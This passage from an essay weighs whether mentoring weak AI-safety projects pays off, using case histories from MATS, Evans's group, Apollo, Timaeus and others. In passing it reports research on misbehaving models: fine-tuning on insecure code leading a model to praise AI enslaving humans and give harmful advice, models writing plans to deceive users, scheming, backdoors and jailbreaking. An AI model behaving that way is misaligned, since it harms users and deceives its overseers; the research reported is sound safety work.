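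Mentors might gain more from having to explain themselves. Feldon and colleagues cite substantial evidence that learners who explain their reasoning get better at solving familiar and new problems. Much of what a good researcher knows is hard to put into words, so a newcomer who keeps asking why could expose a weak assumption. But the evidence comes from learners, who have large gaps in their understanding to find. A mentor who has defended the same agenda for years may repeat a practised answer.

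A mentor also doesn't need a mentee to rehearse an explanation. Nanda recommends summarising a paper in your own words to a language model and asking what you missed. Because models tend to flatter their users, he tells them that a friend wrote the text and wants brutally honest criticism. A mentee can notice things a model misses and may argue back for months, but rehearsing with a model doesn't require committing to a 12-week project.

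Shortlidge and Eddy report that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found no consistent relationship between teaching and research among university faculty. Teaching may have little effect on research, or it may improve faculty's thinking but take enough time from research to roughly cancel the benefit. The effect may also depend on who is teaching and what they teach.

### How large the gain would have to be

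The improvement in a mentor's thinking wouldn't have to be large. If mentoring takes 12 hours that would all have gone into research, a mentor who works 1,800 hours a year would make up for the lost time by being 0.7% more productive that year. For 60 hours of mentoring, the required improvement is 3.3%. If the effect fades after 12 weeks, the required improvement is 2.9% for 12 hours and 14% for 60.

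A change of direction could easily exceed this. Suppose a mentee's question leads the mentor to give up on an unworkable project after one month instead of three. That saves the mentor about 300 hours, which is enough time to mentor 25 people for 12 hours each. On these figures, mentoring would be worthwhile for the mentor's own research if this happened with one mentee in 25. It probably happens less often with a tenth mentee than with a first, because the mentor has already heard the most obvious questions.

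A study could rule out large effects, though nobody could detect a 0.7% improvement by counting papers. MATS could compare the later research of applicants it narrowly accepted as mentors with that of applicants it narrowly rejected. With 40 people in each group, this would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is larger than either effect in the text of the Feldon paper.

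### What a weak project can teach a mentor

A mentor can learn how to manage people on almost any project. They may even learn more about mentoring from a mentee who is stuck, discouraged or out of their depth than from one who needs no help. Wentworth's apprenticeship suggests this, since he drew most of his lessons from what went wrong.

In the Feldon study, some students taught undergraduates and others worked with middle-school science teachers, and the type of teaching made no detectable difference to how much their proposals improved. Middle-school science is far from the research frontier, so this is a small hint that if thinking through other people's experiments builds research skills, the experiments may not need to be important. But the comparison was within a group of only 49 students, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

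It is harder for mentors to learn about alignment itself from a weak project, and the reason depends on what is wrong with the project. If the question is unimportant, even a perfect answer won't change the mentor's plans. If the question is good but the mentee does the work badly, the mentor can't learn much from the result.

A careful project that finds nothing can be very useful to the mentor. For example, a mentor may think an approach has a 30% chance of working. A careful experiment might give a positive result 80% of the time if the approach works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a negative result, the mentor should lower the estimate from 30% to 9%, which may be enough to abandon the approach. A sloppy experiment might give a positive result 50% of the time if the approach works and 40% if it doesn't. A negative result would then lower the estimate only to 26%.

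A mentor can also learn from a bad proposal the first time they see it, because they have to work out exactly why it is bad. But if newcomers keep proposing the same few ideas, as Wentworth reports, that benefit soon runs out. If the mentor learns half as much from each repetition as from the one before, they learn less than twice as much from explaining the same mistake to 20 mentees as from explaining it to one. A mentor who wants to learn from newcomers should choose people who know things the mentor doesn't, or give them questions whose answers could change the mentor's plans.

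Mentors could check in a few minutes whether this is happening. Before the term starts, a mentor would write down their research plan for the next year and the result they expect from each mentee's project. Afterwards, they would note what had changed and whether the mentee was the reason. This would still rely on the mentor's own account of the cause, but that account could be compared with the original plan. If programmes collected these notes from a few hundred mentors, they could also see whether projects that reviewers had rated poorly changed mentors' plans less often than other projects did.

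## Projects and people whose early promise misled

Case histories can show that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. Because people tend to tell the ones with surprising endings, even a large collection couldn't establish whether mentoring weak projects is worthwhile. Case histories can still show whether a well-known success really began as a weak project and how much the mentor's time contributed to it.

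### A result nobody was looking for

One of the most influential recent findings in alignment came from a team that included several mentees. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, suggested sleeping pills to a bored user, and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests.

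On eight selected questions, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect almost disappeared when the training examples contained secure code instead. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the assistant's apparent malice mattered more than the flaws in the code.

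Evans's personal website, *Owain Evans*, lists four of the eight authors as mentees: Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Xuchan Bao and Martín Soto. Tan took part through MATS. Betley, the first author, was hardly a beginner. In 2024, the year Evans lists him as a mentee, NeurIPS accepted two papers he had co-written. He went on to work at Truthful AI, the nonprofit Evans runs.

Evans described the discovery to Filan (2025), a podcaster who had been Evans's mentee in 2016. The team was working on a different paper, about whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. They wanted another habit to test, and Evans suggested insecure code, using examples from the earlier "sleeper agents" study. The trained model could report that it sometimes wrote vulnerable code. When the team asked it to rate its alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a low score.

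Betley wondered whether the model really was misaligned, so he tried open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. Evans was sceptical of the alarming answers at first because he thought the training might simply have broken the model. The team did a lot of work to rule that out.

Other people were surprised too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the team ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, and the respondents didn't expect it. Evans knew of no theory that had predicted it either. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) write in a follow-up *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, that the finding surprised even researchers in the field. These accounts all come from the people who made the discovery, but nobody seems to have said that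 they expected it.

The project that led to the emergent misalignment finding began as a study of self-knowledge in models, with an experienced mentor and capable mentees, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper they had set out to write. The project did not look weak at the start, so a programme that refused every weak project would have kept it. It is a good example of how hard it is to predict which part of a project will matter, but it does not support mentoring weak projects.

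A filter could also have lost the result by rejecting the project at the proposal stage. If a newcomer had proposed spending four months training a model on insecure code to see whether it would start praising Hitler, reviewers who expected nothing to happen might well have called the project weak. Betley didn't have to persuade any reviewers, because he already had the trained model and only needed to ask it some questions. The case supports running quick experiments of the kind Perez recommends and letting mentees pursue something odd for a day.

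Other mentees soon built on the finding. Turner and Soligo, who were at MATS, and their colleagues produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters instead of 32 billion, so studying it takes much less compute. Two of Evans's 2025 mentees, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were first authors on another surprising paper. In one experiment in its journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the team used the insecure code to make a misaligned model and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model also became misaligned. Cloud and Le both now work at Anthropic.

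### Researchers who looked unpromising

In 2015 the organiser of a workshop told Lawrence Chan that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI turned him down for internships in 2017 and 2018 without interviewing him, and conference reviewers harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper. After two years of depression and research he didn't enjoy, he took leave from his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 to work at Redwood Research.

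Chan tells this story in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. By the time he wrote it in early 2023, he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and had worked on at least five papers he was proud of in the previous year.

Beth Barnes, who went on to run an evaluations project, had a research internship that went very badly. She didn't understand her supervisor's code, and she spent most of the summer on what she thought was a deep problem with the algorithm but was actually a simple bug she had introduced at the beginning. She concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research. Later, an AI lab declined to extend her fixed-term role and offered her a very junior operations job instead. Managers at a lab also discussed firing her because nobody was excited about her work.

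Barnes's evaluations project later became METR, an independent nonprofit that tests leading models. Anyone who had judged her by the internship would have badly underestimated her. But the internship wasn't a success for mentoring either, since she nearly gave up research because of it. A supervisor who spent an hour reading the code with her might have found the bug, so the poor result may reflect the supervision as much as it reflects Barnes.

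What happened next was closer to the defenders' story. When one of Barnes's managers left, Paul Christiano, the center's founder, took over supervising her. She worried that he was stuck with her and that she was wasting his time, but he later chose to hire her. She also credits her progress to using simple tools she understood, and to a Redwood coding course where she worked in pairs and learned that she wasn't much slower than people with better credentials. She thinks she probably fell short of the course's usual admission standard, so a slightly stricter cut-off might have kept her out.

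Not everyone misjudged Chan and Barnes. Berkeley had admitted Chan to a doctorate, and AI labs had hired Barnes before they had doubts about her. Their histories suggest that evaluators disagree a lot, which is a reason to apply to several places and perhaps to give applicants more than one reviewer. But neither case is evidence that a mentor should take on someone every evaluator has rejected.

Early judgments of finished papers can also mislead. Chan notes that a preprint server twice rejected Nanda's work on grokking, in which a model suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. ICLR later gave an updated version a spotlight. Three reviewers gave an early Redwood paper scores of 3, 5 and 9.

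Chan wrote the essay to encourage people who give up too easily, and he picked examples that suited that aim. He had no reason to include someone who failed an internship, kept trying for five years and got nowhere.

### Two organisations that credit MATS

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative. OpenAI and Anthropic have included Apollo's evaluations in the safety reports for many of their models, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo in 2023 and runs it, says in MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

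His explanation is about the founders' relationships more than his project there. He says that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them build that familiarity and watch each other work without committing to anything. His published work from the programme was on interpretability, including double descent, where a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as it grows, whereas Apollo is best known for evaluating scheming. The founders would still have met even if the double descent work had been weak.

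A funder had already spotted Hobbhahn's promise several months before he started at MATS. He had been doing a doctorate in machine learning since 2020, and he joined the research group Epoch part-time in June 2022. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* records that he received a grant of about $30,000 the following month for AI safety research alongside his doctorate. The fund cites his good record of writing on the subject and his place in a highly selective German scholarship programme.

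If Hobbhahn is right about MATS, Apollo alone could have made up for the time spent mentoring his whole cohort. Its 58 mentees would have used 696 hours of mentors' time at 12 hours each, or 3,480 hours at 60 hours each. The higher figure is about two years of one researcher's work, which an organisation of ten researchers does in under three months. If those ten would otherwise have done work 90% as valuable, Apollo would need about two years to make up for the mentors' time, and it has existed for more than three. This estimate treats an hour at Apollo as equal to an hour of a mentor's time, and it credits mentoring with friendships that a cheaper residency might also have produced.

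Timaeus came out of the same cohort and the same stream, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic ran. Its director, Jesse Hoogland, had a master's degree in physics and had co-founded a health-technology start-up. In MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he calls the programme the turning point that set him up to become a technical researcher. While there, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. The agenda draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn.

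In the 2024 alumni survey, one respondent listed two conferences on singular learning theory as a result of MATS. The respondent answered that the outcome probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers can't all be true of the same conference, though they may refer to different ones. Even an alumnus who is sure a programme mattered may find it hard to say whether it created something or only made it happen sooner.

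Hubinger stayed on as an adviser to Timaeus after the programme. In 2026 Timaeus merged with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a nonprofit that looks for theoretical reasons to be confident that AI systems will stay aligned. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows how much one large funder now expects from this work. It is too early to know whether the theory will make advanced AI safer.

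### Projects that didn't work out

Refine was an incubator that ran for about three months in 2022. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, wanted to produce researchers with radically new alignment agendas, like Wentworth and Kosoy. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he judged the programme a failure by that standard, which organisers rarely do.

None of the five participants did this. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't very different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, and a fourth had moved into helping the field grow. The fifth thought they needed more training before working on alignment.

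Shimi blamed the design more than the participants. He had advertised in the usual online communities, where he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He had also started giving feedback on people's ideas before they understood the alignment problem well, so he spent much of his time translating those ideas into something relevant. A mentor whose mentee invents a project in the first week could easily have the same problem.

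The participants were much happier. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it was more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Together they published about 25 posts, some of which Shimi found exciting. He also learned a lot about management.

His target was also very hard to meet. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, there was a 59% chance that none of the five would. At 25% each, the chance was still 24%. He counted the results only a few weeks after the programme ended, though even an excellent new agenda might take years to develop. The score of 0 out of 5 is therefore weak evidence that the idea was bad.

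Shimi's reason for stopping matters more to mentors. He thought most other people who ran programmes were better at it, while almost nobody else was doing his research on how to tackle alignment. He had also come to suspect that training the next generation was partly a way to leave them the hardest questions. He might have carried on if he hadn't had a research plan of his own. He had tried running a programme and concluded that his time was better spent on research, but whether he was right depends on what he did with the time he saved. A commenter pointed out that Refine had no one-to-one mentors, so it doesn't show that an apprenticeship would have failed.

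Experienced teams lose projects too. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* reports on four projects for which Timaeus had asked donors for $670,000. Donors gave $80,680, Timaeus received some funding from elsewhere, and its priorities changed.

| Proposed project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Evaluating models by understanding them better | Timaeus never published the main study, partly because others reached some of the same ideas, but used some of the rest in another paper |
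| Detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour | Timaeus didn't build a detector, but someone else succeeded with a closely related method |
| Whether a bias towards simple solutions could produce deceptive models | Timaeus published a position paper and continues related work |
| Jailbreaking a model with a very long list of examples | Timaeus didn't do the project, but studied related questions |

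The other team's success suggests that the backdoor project was a good idea and that Timaeus lacked the time or money for it. Someone who looked only at what Timaeus finished would probably call the project a failure. If a mentee had proposed it and then dropped it, the mentor might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the mentee's judgement.

Some careers stall as well. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they could do much good. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that in December 2024, 17% of the mentees who had stayed for the extension after the winter 2023–24 cohort had not yet found employment, while 61% were working full-time on AI safety. Neither figure shows what these people would have done without MATS.

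### A list from 2022

In late 2022, someone in the field published a list of what they considered exciting work from the past year by junior alignment researchers. The list is useful because its author chose the entries before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Tamera Lanham's entry has aged well. Lanham explored whether a model could be made to reason honestly in writing, so that people could read its reasoning, while many others studied models' internal numbers to learn what they were thinking. AI companies have since made the idea far more practical by building models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Evans told 80,000 Hours that follow-up studies of emergent misalignment had found models writing out plans to deceive a user. He thinks reading models' reasoning is a useful check for now, but he isn't sure how reliable it will remain.

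Lanham went to work at Anthropic. A newcomer's project had no obvious role in the companies' move to reasoning models, so a mentor in 2022 could have judged the idea sensibly and still badly underestimated it. Other people may have reached the same idea independently.

Lauro Langosco's entry was a paper on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The 2026 *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment treats goal misgeneralisation as a traditional concern about language models and cites Langosco's work. Langosco's co-author Jacob Pfau joined the UK institute's alignment team and then became a founding member of Resolution. Another co-author, David Krueger, is a professor and was Evans's mentee in 2016.

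Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote an overview of what everyone in technical alignment was doing. Such overviews date quickly, but the list's author admired the pair's willingness to criticise senior people. According to Longterm Wiki, Larsen is now at the AI Futures Project, so he is still in the field but not doing the kind of research he surveyed.

Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote down her own ideas for solving alignment before reading anyone else's, so that she could return to them if she began to think like everybody else. The author praised the exercise but didn't expect any of the ideas to work, so it would be unfair to judge that entry by whether anyone used them. The author listed Vivek Hebbar only as someone whose future work they looked forward to, which left no project to judge.

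The list also mentioned Alex Turner, though the author thought "junior" didn't quite fit him. He now mentors at MATS.

On this evidence, the author was fairly good at spotting promise. At least two of the four main entries contained ideas that researchers still use, and several of the people stayed. But the author was friends with several of them and could include only work that was already published. A proper test would also need a list of junior researchers whose work had excited nobody, because if half of them had done just as well, the author's enthusiasm would be weak evidence of promise.

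### The stories people remember

None of the successes clearly began with a mentor knowingly supervising a weak project. Several of the most valuable outcomes came from things nobody planned. Betley asked a few extra questions, Apollo's founders got to know each other, and Hoogland found a subject he wanted to pursue. A mentor who fills a mentee's whole week with assigned experiments may get a better poster but miss outcomes like these. However, free time and good company don't necessarily require many hours from a senior researcher.

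Successful people also get far more attention. MATS quotes Hobbhahn and Hoogland when it recruits applicants. Its profiles include three notable alumni from a cohort of 58, but none of the other 55. MATS reports that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded a safety or security organisation that is still active, so founders are unusual even among alumni. Failed founders have less reason to write a testimonial, and few organisers publish an account as frank as Shimi's.

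Stories of mistaken rejections would be common even if selectors were usually right. MATS made no offer to about 2,080 of its summer 2026 applicants. If only 1% of them went on to do outstanding work, that cohort alone would produce about 21 stories like Chan's. The other 99% wouldn't make memorable stories, though some might have done well with a mentor.

MATS could get a fairer set of cases by picking 20 people at random from the winter 2022–23 cohort and finding out what happened to them and their projects. On average, the sample would include one of the three alumni MATS already celebrates and 19 people it hasn't written about.
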